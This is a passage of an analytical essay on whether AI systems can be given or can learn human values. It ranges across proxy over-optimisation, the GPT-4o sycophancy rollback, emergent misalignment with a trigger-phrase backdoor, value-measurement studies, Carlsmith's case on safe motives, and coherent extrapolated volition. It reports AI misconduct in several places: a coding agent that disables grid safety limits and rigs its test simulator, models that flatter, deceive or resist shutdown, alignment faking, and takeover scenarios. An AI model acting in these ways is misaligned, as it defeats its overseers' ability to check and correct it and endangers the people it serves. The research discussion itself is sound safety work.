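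With an efficient robot, the person should include in the proxy the attributes for which the resources needed for a small increase would currently add the most utility. At first, any rise in the proxy then also raises true utility. Suppose the world's three attributes start at 1, 4 and 4, giving a utility of 5. The person tells the robot to increase the first, x, and it takes equally from the other two. When all three reach 3, utility is 5.20, and the person should stop the robot. If they don't, it continues to 9, 0 and 0, where utility is only 3.

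The two remedies can be combined. At each step, the person mentions the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. In the model, the world then converges on the best possible state.

This shows that people can get good results without writing a complete objective. But they have to compare all the attributes at every step, and they cannot compare one that nobody has thought of. They also have to react faster than the robot changes the world, and the robot must not interfere when they try to change its objective.

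### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify if nobody could correct the objective later. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, and contrast them with objectives that judge actions directly, as when a machine learns to imitate people.

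One definition of catastrophe starts by comparing two robots. The first follows random instructions from an untrained neural network, so it probably falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold set between these two outcomes. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, since the first robot lacks the skill to do much damage.

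One of their examples is a superintelligent coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but as with the Outcome Pump, there are too many others to forbid in advance.

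Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits the proxy must contain about what the designer really wants:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If v is the safety threshold and q is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, then

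D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

The division by p is needed because knowing one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. The objective has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one of them.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. No designer could supply that much information. But the result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With v = 1/2 and q = one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes, which is only slightly more than the human genome can hold.

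D could be far larger if nearly every conceivable outcome is worthless. This would happen if "outcomes" included every possible stream of sensor data, since most of those streams are noise. Most of the bits would then be needed to separate ordinary worlds from noise, and a capable machine could learn that difference without the designer's help. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that knowing which outcomes are possible provides no information about which are good.

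It also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other, even one that differs only by a comma in one email. The researchers call this a limitation and offer a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a group such as "futures where people are healthy and free" contains an enormous variety of outcomes, and the agent has to reach only one. If there were ten billion of them and each independently had a one in a billion chance of being possible, at least one would almost certainly be possible, so dividing by p would make almost no difference.

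The mathematics therefore shows that a safe fixed objective needs a prohibitive amount of information if good outcomes are rare and hard to generalise about. Yudkowsky and Grace's disagreement over fragility was about whether human values meet these conditions.

### Flattery in a trained system

Developers have already seen milder losses of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

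OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

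The thumbs-up signal measured whether people liked an answer, which does matter to them, but not whether the answer was good for them. Adding information about what people want can make an objective worse if it takes weight away from something more important.

OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A trial that measures approval cannot easily detect that a model is too flattering. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for flattery and promised to treat personality problems as reasons to block a release.

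This is only one case, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much damage the thumbs-up signal did by itself. It supports the argument for continuing correction, since people noticed the error and reversed it within days. They could do this because the old model still existed and the new one did nothing to stop them. Correcting an objective for everyone at once may be harder. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default personality can suit 500 million people a week.

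### Sameness across answers

Variety is easy to leave out of an objective because only a collection of answers can have it. Suppose a model can compare time to ten things. A river scores 0.61 and the other nine score 0.60. If training rewards each answer separately, a perfect optimiser will choose the river every time. Users lose the other nine metaphors for a gain of 0.01, even though no single answer is bad.

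Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported a possible example of this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They argued that models repeat themselves and one another, that this threatens human creativity, and that developers need to change how they train models.

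Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant comparison and many less common ones, rather than two clusters. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested.

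Schaeffer and colleagues had a more serious objection to how the original study measured similarity. The study treated scores above 0.7 or 0.8 as signs of sameness, and compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, which have almost nothing in common. When they instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and people might also mostly compare time to a river.

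These studies show that some answers are strikingly alike, but not that training on individual scores is the cause. Models may have learned a popular metaphor from human writing. The loss of variety is also partly reversible. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, so the models could still produce other metaphors.

### Stopping early and correcting mistakes

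If the worst losses come from pushing a proxy to its limit, one answer is to stop before that point. In the example with square roots, cutting z from 3 units to 1 gives the robot 69% of the possible proxy gain but causes only 21% of the loss in true utility. Removing the last tenth of a unit of z adds only 0.02 to the proxy and lowers true utility by 0.29.

Marklund and colleagues describe two common ways to limit optimisation. Developers can stop training early, an approach for which they cite 2022 work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on the over-optimisation of learned rewards. Or they can penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the second method, the chance of choosing an option x is proportional to

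P₀(x) × e^(λr(x))

where P₀ is the chance of choosing it before optimisation, r is its score and λ is the strength of the optimisation. If the ten metaphors about time start out equally likely, the river's share is about 11% when λ is 10, and 99.96% when λ is 1,000. Gentle optimisation preserves the variety even though the objective never mentions it.

The researchers prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy optimised at some strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The main condition is that these uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they work. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength, and the improvement could be tiny.

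Finding it is hard because designers usually see the proxy and not the true utility. In the example with nine units, the proxy keeps rising until the end, so designers can't tell from it when the robot should stop. They need an independent way to notice the loss, such as the expert testers who noticed it at OpenAI.

Limits also prevent some good results when the machine would have used its ability well. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. A machine that must stay close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find a new cure, though it is also less likely to cause a new kind of disaster.

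Marklund and colleagues would prefer a method that does not make the machine less capable, and suggest letting it keep learning what people want. It could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could respond to what it does. People then would not have to specify all their values in advance, but the method takes their attention and works only if they notice mistakes while they can still undo them.

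The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device rates any future in which the user presses it as extremely bad. The designers presumably meant this to rule out results that people would regret. But when the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes them. Because the user never pressed the button, the device does not rate this future as extremely bad.

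## Whether AI can learn complex values from human data

Programs can learn to recognise cats from labelled photographs, even though nobody has written a rule that picks out every cat. Value learning applies the same idea to goals, with designers having a machine infer what people value from data instead of giving it a written list. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine will do what its programmers built it to do, which may not be what they intended. He considers how to build one that learns what to value, for instance from labelled training data.

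The designers still have to decide what the machine learns about. Computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at CHAI wants to build machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while being unsure what those preferences are. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sums up MIRI's objection with a joke about a machine that is unsure what humanity's favourite colour is but plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

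Suppose this machine is 60% sure that the right colour is blue. It scores 1 for the right colour and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.01 for asking. Its expected score is 0.99 if it asks and only 0.6 if it guesses, so it asks, which makes it seem humble. Nobody ever wanted the paperclips, but once the machine is more than 99% sure of the colour, it has no reason to ask again or to let anyone correct it.

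### Learning what a face looks like

Programs that generate faces learn from photographs, without a written definition of a face. Grace points out that almost none of the faces they produce are obviously deformed, let alone missing a nose. She once saw one made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures rarer if they cared to. She thinks a person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky chose his examples.

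Grace adds that people may also learn many of their values from examples. If so, a machine's values would differ from a person's for the same sort of reason that people's values differ from each other's, and developers could probably reduce the machine's errors by giving it more data. She makes an exception for a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

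Soares was not persuaded, and asked whether the image that scores highest as a face would look human. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a recogniser scores any image by how much it resembles a face. These scores can be accurate for photographs and badly wrong for other images. When people have searched for a recogniser's highest-scoring image without keeping the search near ordinary pictures, they have tended to get nightmarish patterns. A machine that looks for the plan with the highest score for goodness does the same kind of search.

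Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a network this way. The most probable output of a face generator is an ordinary face, and a machine could similarly choose among plausible plans instead of searching all possible plans for the one with the highest score. This would help, but like other limits on optimisation it has a drawback, because a very good future may look nothing like the examples the machine learned from.

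It isn't obvious how to test Soares's prediction. Carlsmith reports that current image models draw quite reasonable cats when asked for the most cat-like image possible. He leans towards the harder test of searching for the image a network most confidently classifies as a cat, since asking may not turn up that image, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But he is unsure what the same search would find if it could be run on a human brain, and whether the result would look human.

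What a machine has learned about values is also harder to check than what it has learned about faces. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, but people can easily mistake a bad plan for a good one. A machine that learns from their approval may therefore learn to produce plans that only look good.

The cost of an error matters as well. A program that produces one bad face in a million is excellent, and its developers can learn from the bad one. If a machine makes a catastrophic decision one time in a million, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in its first million decisions is

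1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Grace's comparison is good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts without leaving out something as large as a nose, but much weaker evidence that powerfully optimising for the learned concepts would be safe.

### GPT-4's moral judgement

Language models let people examine the question more directly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already fairly good at telling good outcomes from bad ones. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should take this as evidence that alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals people intend, was easier than they had believed.

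Barnett was impressed that anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement almost as good as an average person's. This goes further than claiming that GPT-4 understood human values, because a machine could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer. He expected later models to work as a usable "human value function", which programmers could then build into other systems. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and agreed that making a machine care would be a further problem.

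He also thought that an average person's judgement was a fair standard. In the essay about the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky wrote of capturing all the judgements "you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgements, not an ideal extrapolation of humanity's wishes. But a model can judge only what someone describes to it. If the description of a rescue leaves out how the mother got out of the building, even perfect moral judgement won't reveal that she fell from a window.

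Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, accurate prediction is straightforward in theory, while shaping what a machine prefers is hard. Complexity matters because it increases the amount of information that has to get into the machine's preferences. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one but do not solve the main problem.

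Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Barnett had not made. One participant tried to summarize the remaining disagreement: Yudkowsky thought the goal was a small target that nobody would hit by chance, while Barnett thought a very short program could now point to it just by asking GPT what was good. Another participant objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve the problem.

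Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would know little about the situation and could not keep up with a superintelligence, whereas a language model can be part of the system whose decisions it judges. They are right that this makes the model far more useful than the stranger. But if the rest of the system searches for whatever the model rates highest, Soares's worry about the highest-scoring face applies again.

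If GPT-4's judgement is good enough, its success also puts an upper limit on how much information human values contain, because a description of them must fit inside the model along with everything else it has learned. That limit is high, since one commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account would therefore have led people to expect that a network this large could hold human values.

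### What the early texts predicted

Some of MIRI's early writing clearly supports Yudkowsky's version of events. A research agenda that Barnett himself quotes warns that a system clever enough to work out its designers' intentions might still not act on them. It gives the example of people, who keep using contraception after they learn why sex evolved. Yudkowsky's 2006 replies to Hibbard also concerned a machine that would not correct its goals just because they weren't what its programmers meant. Soares remembered people saying that an AI would of course learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

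Other texts support Barnett. An Arbital article describes the ideal solution to "value identification" as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns how good it is. It says this would probably solve the whole problem, because a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts. The article also suggests that a rule for learning this function from evidence might be much shorter than the function, but says nobody had yet proposed a formal rule that survived criticism. Elsewhere, Arbital expects complexity to be a central difficulty in identifying values.

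In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, calling it a "pretty realistic" fictional portrayal of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was both designing a good way to learn values and making the system pursue what it had learned. So it is hard to argue that MIRI only ever worried about getting a machine to care about human values.

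The phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Bensinger, supports MIRI's side less than it seems to. The machine in the essay pursues the goal its programmers wrote and is indifferent only to what they meant by it. The flawed goal is already in place by the time the machine is intelligent enough to understand them. Barnett later wrote that many people around 2015 expected AI systems to follow flawed instructions to extremes in this way, and that language models mostly do not.

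The early writers seem to have been most clearly wrong about timing. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he answered, "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. If AI had learned to understand people only when it was about to become too powerful to control, nobody could have used that understanding to design its goals. GPT-4 showed that people can have a fairly good description of human values well before AI reaches that point.

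It was harder to settle whether GPT-4 cared. One researcher asked how critics could know that GPT-4 only predicted what people would prefer and had no preferences of its own. A sceptic replied that the model only produces probabilities for the next word and that programmers decide what to do with them. That is true, but whatever produces the probabilities could still have something like a motive. If a change in training reliably makes a model flatter people less, that is some evidence about its motives as well as its knowledge.

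### Whether goodness has a simple core

Yudkowsky thought that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, unlike goodness. Bensinger defended a version of this claim by arguing that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A machine with a serious flaw in its reasoning will probably make mistakes in both astrophysics and economics, so training on either subject can help correct the flaw. But a machine can be excellent at both subjects without caring about human welfare.

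Bensinger gave the example of a machine whose designers want it to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more of them. It will then behave just like a machine that wants diamonds, so training would not favour one over the other. He also thought that a machine with half of human values would be under no particular pressure to acquire the rest, whereas skills tend to support one another.

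A critic replied that trainers can penalise bad preferences as easily as false beliefs. If a model learns never to lie, trainers can mark it down when it refuses to lie to Nazis, and it will learn the exception. The corrections become more detailed as its mistakes become smaller. This explains well how training can improve behaviour that people can judge, but it does not answer the example of the machine that makes diamonds for the sake of pi.

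Another commenter connected the dispute to conditional complexity. A machine with a good model of people needs only a short pointer to their values, but it needs only short pointers to other goals too. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to point to, with each extra bit halving a goal's chances. If human values take 20 bits to pick out and some other goal that would produce the same behaviour in training takes 15, the other goal is

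2²⁰⁻¹⁵ = 32

times as likely. A better model of the world might save eight bits on each pointer, but the ratio would still be 32. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how well this describes real training. They illustrate why it may not be enough for human values to become easier to find, if the alternatives do too.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which would be surprising if human values had no common core. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original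 GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that they fixed in advance, the share was about 6%.

The code itself does not explain the change. In a control experiment, a model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become hostile. So the first model appears to have learned from its examples that it was the sort of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and to have behaved that way in other contexts.

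Later work found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to general questions were misaligned. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that patterns inside a model, including one linked to "toxic" characters, partly controlled the effect. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the misalignment.

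Yudkowsky wrote on social media that he would not have predicted Betley's result, and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that training was linking good things together into a central preference that included even secure code.

The experiments count against the claim that goodness has no core that generalises, at least as models trained on human writing represent it. They suggest that a model's values are connected, so changing one changes many others. Bensinger denied something close to this. But the connection may come from human writing, where people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, and it might not extend to choices that nobody has written about. It also doesn't make goodness simple, because "good" and "bad" refer to a model that contains most of the information.

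The same connection makes mistakes in training more dangerous, since a few thousand examples of one fault can spoil a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The damage can also be hard to notice. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if a certain phrase appeared in the request, it gave hostile answers only when the phrase was there, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

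### Values in current systems

Researchers have begun to measure which values AI systems express. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, the company's AI model, in February 2025. They used an AI model to pick out about 308,000 that involved subjective judgement and to label the values in Claude's answers. They found 3,307 different values, and helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Many values depended on the subject. For example, Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed history.

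This looks like pluralism in practice, although the count of 3,307 depends on how finely the labels divide values, and some labels surely overlap. The study measured what Claude expressed in ordinary conversations, and a model could express concern for healthy boundaries because it cares about users or only because training rewarded such answers.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looked for the preferences behind such answers. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models made more consistent choices, but some of the implied values were not what most developers would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

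Nobody wrote these exchange rates into GPT-4o, and people would not have predicted them from its answers to ordinary moral questions. Barnett's case for a usable human value function therefore looks weaker when the function has to compare outcomes precisely, as an optimiser would require. However, a model that has to pick one of two outcomes may seem to have a preference when it is indifferent, and its choices may depend on the wording. The study does not show that GPT-4o would act on these rates if it had the power to.

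In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tries to write down plural values. It mostly asks Claude to use good judgement instead of following fixed rules, and lists considerations to weigh, including people's autonomy, creativity, privacy, fair treatment, access to information, and the welfare of animals. Like Frankena's list, the constitution names these values without fully defining them. It can be short because Claude has already learned from human writing what the words mean.

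The constitution also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is also meant to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even above its broader ethical judgement, because Anthropic's training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. The document thus does not assume that Anthropic has described human values correctly, or that Claude has fully adopted them.

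A written description works only if training makes a model act on it. A model may overstep the limits its developers set because it misjudges or disregards them, and these two faults need different remedies. A better understanding of what people want would help only with misjudgement.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will not give a superintelligence the goals its developers want. Training rewards good behaviour, but it produces a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour during training. At least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, meaning the machine can always satisfy it a little more by using more matter and energy. They conclude that the machine will therefore take control of the world and create a future that contains nothing people value.

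This is not quite the argument of *Value is Fragile*. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explained that the book doesn't rely heavily on that thesis, because current technology is "not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as a machine that cares about love, fun and novelty but not about music. He expects training to get parts of the machine's goal roughly right, but the outcomes the machine most prefers to be far from anything its developers had in mind.

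He returned to the subject in *On Fleshling Safety* (2025), a fictional dialogue in which two machines come across early humans and argue about whether the species could one day become dangerous. Reversing the roles makes it easier to see that behaviour in one environment may reveal little about behaviour in another.

Carlsmith accepts much of this in his essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, and grants for the sake of argument that a machine would ruin the future if it optimised hard enough for long-term goals that were slightly wrong. But he denies that developers need to get a machine's long-term goals exactly right. He wants machines that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to take power, and thinks there is more room for error in building these.

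Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging actions and judging outcomes. An honest agent, in his sense, refuses to lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. It does not try to minimise the number of lies in the world. He imagines a machine that has learned a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The difference might be disastrous if the machine tried to fill the universe with schmonesty, but if it only uses schmonesty to rule out actions, it will behave well as long as the two concepts match on the actions that matter. Similarly, two people can disagree about odd hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy.

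A hypothetical example shows how this could fail. Suppose a machine has 10,000 possible ways to make money, and its concept of schmonesty wrongly allows ten that are dishonest. If it picks one of the 10,000 at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking one of those ten. But if dishonesty is more profitable and the machine looks for the most profitable action that schmonesty allows, it will choose one of the ten every time. Even when a machine uses a concept only to rule out actions, pursuing its other goals can lead it to the actions that the concept wrongly allows.

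Carlsmith sees two main problems for his approach. The first is that if designers forbid one route to power, a machine with an ambitious goal may find another that the prohibition does not cover. The second is how much weight to give the prohibitions. With too little, the machine will override them when enough is at stake, and with too much, it may be too cautious to be useful. He thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, and hopes to make the problem easier by limiting the machine's opportunities as well as its motives.

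Carlsmith also offers some evidence that motives may turn out less strange than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so their motives can form around those concepts. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness around which natural selection could shape their motives. Fairly simple training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people often count a model's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

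When he wrote the essay, he knew of models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had learned. He had seen no worrying case of a model doing so to pursue an alien long-term goal. This is only weak reassurance, since a model that hid such a goal well would have gone unnoticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's systems rarely meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large change in circumstances by making a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to take power, then training and testing it again at its new level before relying on it. The system would still eventually have its first real opportunity to take power, but the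 change might be much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

Carlsmith compares learning values with learning to recognise images. Neural networks do not recognise cats in the way people do, and someone can deliberately fool them with images that would not fool a person, but they classify most new photographs correctly. Carlsmith argues that an AI with strange motives might be just as reliable at rejecting dangerous actions, although an AI that could destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than a program that sorts photographs.

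Nobody has rigorously argued that small errors in a machine's willingness to accept correction would usually lead it to seize power. Carlsmith thinks this claim matters more than the fragility of value. He also thinks researchers can study part of it now by training models to reject forbidden options in one set of situations and then testing them in very different ones. He would still try extremely hard not to rely on superintelligent machines whose motives nobody understands, and he hopes less capable systems will help researchers find a safer way to build superintelligent ones.

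## What a good future should preserve, and whose values count

If developers could give a powerful machine any values they liked, they would still have to choose which ones. Suppose people in 1750 had owned such a machine. If they had told it to preserve their values exactly as they were, it would have preserved slavery for as long as it ran. They could instead have told it to preserve the standards they used to criticise their values, such as the idea that cruelty needs a justification. A machine that applied those standards consistently might have ended slavery. A third option would have been to ask it only to keep them free to change their minds.

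Yudkowsky called these standards metamorals. *Value is Fragile* illustrates their importance with mousetraps. Someone who breaks the rules of mousetrap design to build a better trap still has a standard for what counts as better, whereas dropping every rule produces only a heap of wood shavings.

Preserving present values would also preserve their mistakes, but preserving only the freedom to change would allow people to remove boredom in one generation and sympathy in the next, with everyone content at each step. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a society might keep typical values of the early 21st century and miss centuries of moral progress, or that its values might drift until they were worthless. They add that a society too anxious about moral error could become so meddling and fearful that it made no progress.

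### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to preserve metamorals while letting morals change. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that people would share.

Yudkowsky explained "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B even though he chose box A. In a harder case, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. A machine that could examine Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less.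 His volition would then not include the murder. Fred's own standard rules it out, which is why the proposal preserves metamorals. Yudkowsky also distinguished what is "human", meaning what people are, from what is "humane", meaning what they wish they were.

Yudkowsky used three terms to describe how trustworthy an extrapolation of a person's wishes is. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

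Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, because people's wishes would not count as votes. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

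Under the proposal, designers do not have to list everything people value, but they still have to specify how the extrapolation works. Yudkowsky admitted that calling a program a volition extrapolator does not make it one. A program could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and infer his wishes from the waving of its leaves. Less absurd procedures could give different results from one another, since the person Fred becomes may depend on which arguments he hears first and who he grows up with.

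The machine would also have an authority that people rightly deny one another. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, no friend or politician should claim to know his volition better than he does, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". A machine might do better on both counts, but Fred could not easily check.

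### Keeping the future open

If a machine extrapolated people's wishes once and then enforced the result forever, it could take away their freedom to keep revising those wishes, even if it had extrapolated them well. This would be lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. A dictator with obedient machines could also cause it.

Because lock-in is permanent, small risks add up. If each century carries a chance p of lock-in, the chance that the future is still open after n centuries is

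(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of lock-in is 1% per century, the chance of avoiding it is 37% after 100 centuries and 0.004% after 1,000. A society that wants to stay free to revise its values therefore has to keep reducing the risk, not just avoid choosing lock-in. One way might be a rule that nobody may ever take permanent control, though that rule would itself have to be very hard to revise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think settling space could be dangerous, because the first settlers may claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach. They think this could happen within years or decades if AI causes very rapid industrial growth. The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking carefully about them.

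MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks people know almost nothing about what the best futures would be like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, many options would remain open, and society would make important decisions carefully. His proposals for keeping options open include making some commitments explicitly temporary and slowing down any sudden acceleration in AI.

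### What Fun Theory would keep and change

Yudkowsky condensed his Fun Theory series into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice on imagining a world where people might want to live. He recommended picturing a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while, rather than the moment they first hear about it. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he would never have to work again and that the streets were paved with gold, but he might be less happy two months later.

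Much of the list describes things to keep. People should face hard challenges, meet new experiences, use their senses and bodies, and do things for themselves with tools they understand. What they do should have lasting consequences, because playing one great video game after another does not make a life story. They should also shape their own lives. Yudkowsky suggested that a good world might run on stable rules, the same for everyone, so no powerful machine would need to arrange each person's life.

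He was willing to change other things, including the balance between pleasure and pain. The pain an unskilled torturer can cause in thirty seconds is more intense than the pleasure a very skilled lover can give in thirty minutes. One remedy would be to make pain proportionate, so that touching a hot stove still caused a blister but a moment's inattention never put anyone in a wheelchair for life. Another would be to abolish pain altogether. He said the second could not work in fiction, but did not say which would be better in reality.

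People also dislike being overshadowed. Their ancestors lived in bands of about 50, where many could be the best at something, but people today compare themselves with billions. A designer could change people's emotions so that being overshadowed no longer bothered them, or keep vastly superior minds out of their way. Yudkowsky generally preferred changing the environment to changing minds, and small changes to minds over large ones. He thought altering minds was harder and ethically more fraught, and that anyone planning a large change would soon be unable to imagine its results.

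None of this was meant to make the future comfortable for people alive today. Yudkowsky thought parts of the modern world would horrify Benjamin Franklin precisely because the world had improved. One commenter asked how anyone could know it had improved, since Franklin's moral thinking might have been better than ours. Another replied that people's terminal values had hardly changed since Franklin's time, and that moral progress had mostly consisted of lifting taboos that got in the way of those values. A third pointed out that the people who held those taboos probably thought they were terminal values too. If so, instructing a machine built in Franklin's day to keep terminal values and drop taboos would have helped only if the machine could tell them apart better than its builders could.

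Yudkowsky noted at the end that he had not written about humour, although a world without laughter would be sad. Even his long and careful list of what makes life good left out something nearly everyone values.

### Keeping things because they exist

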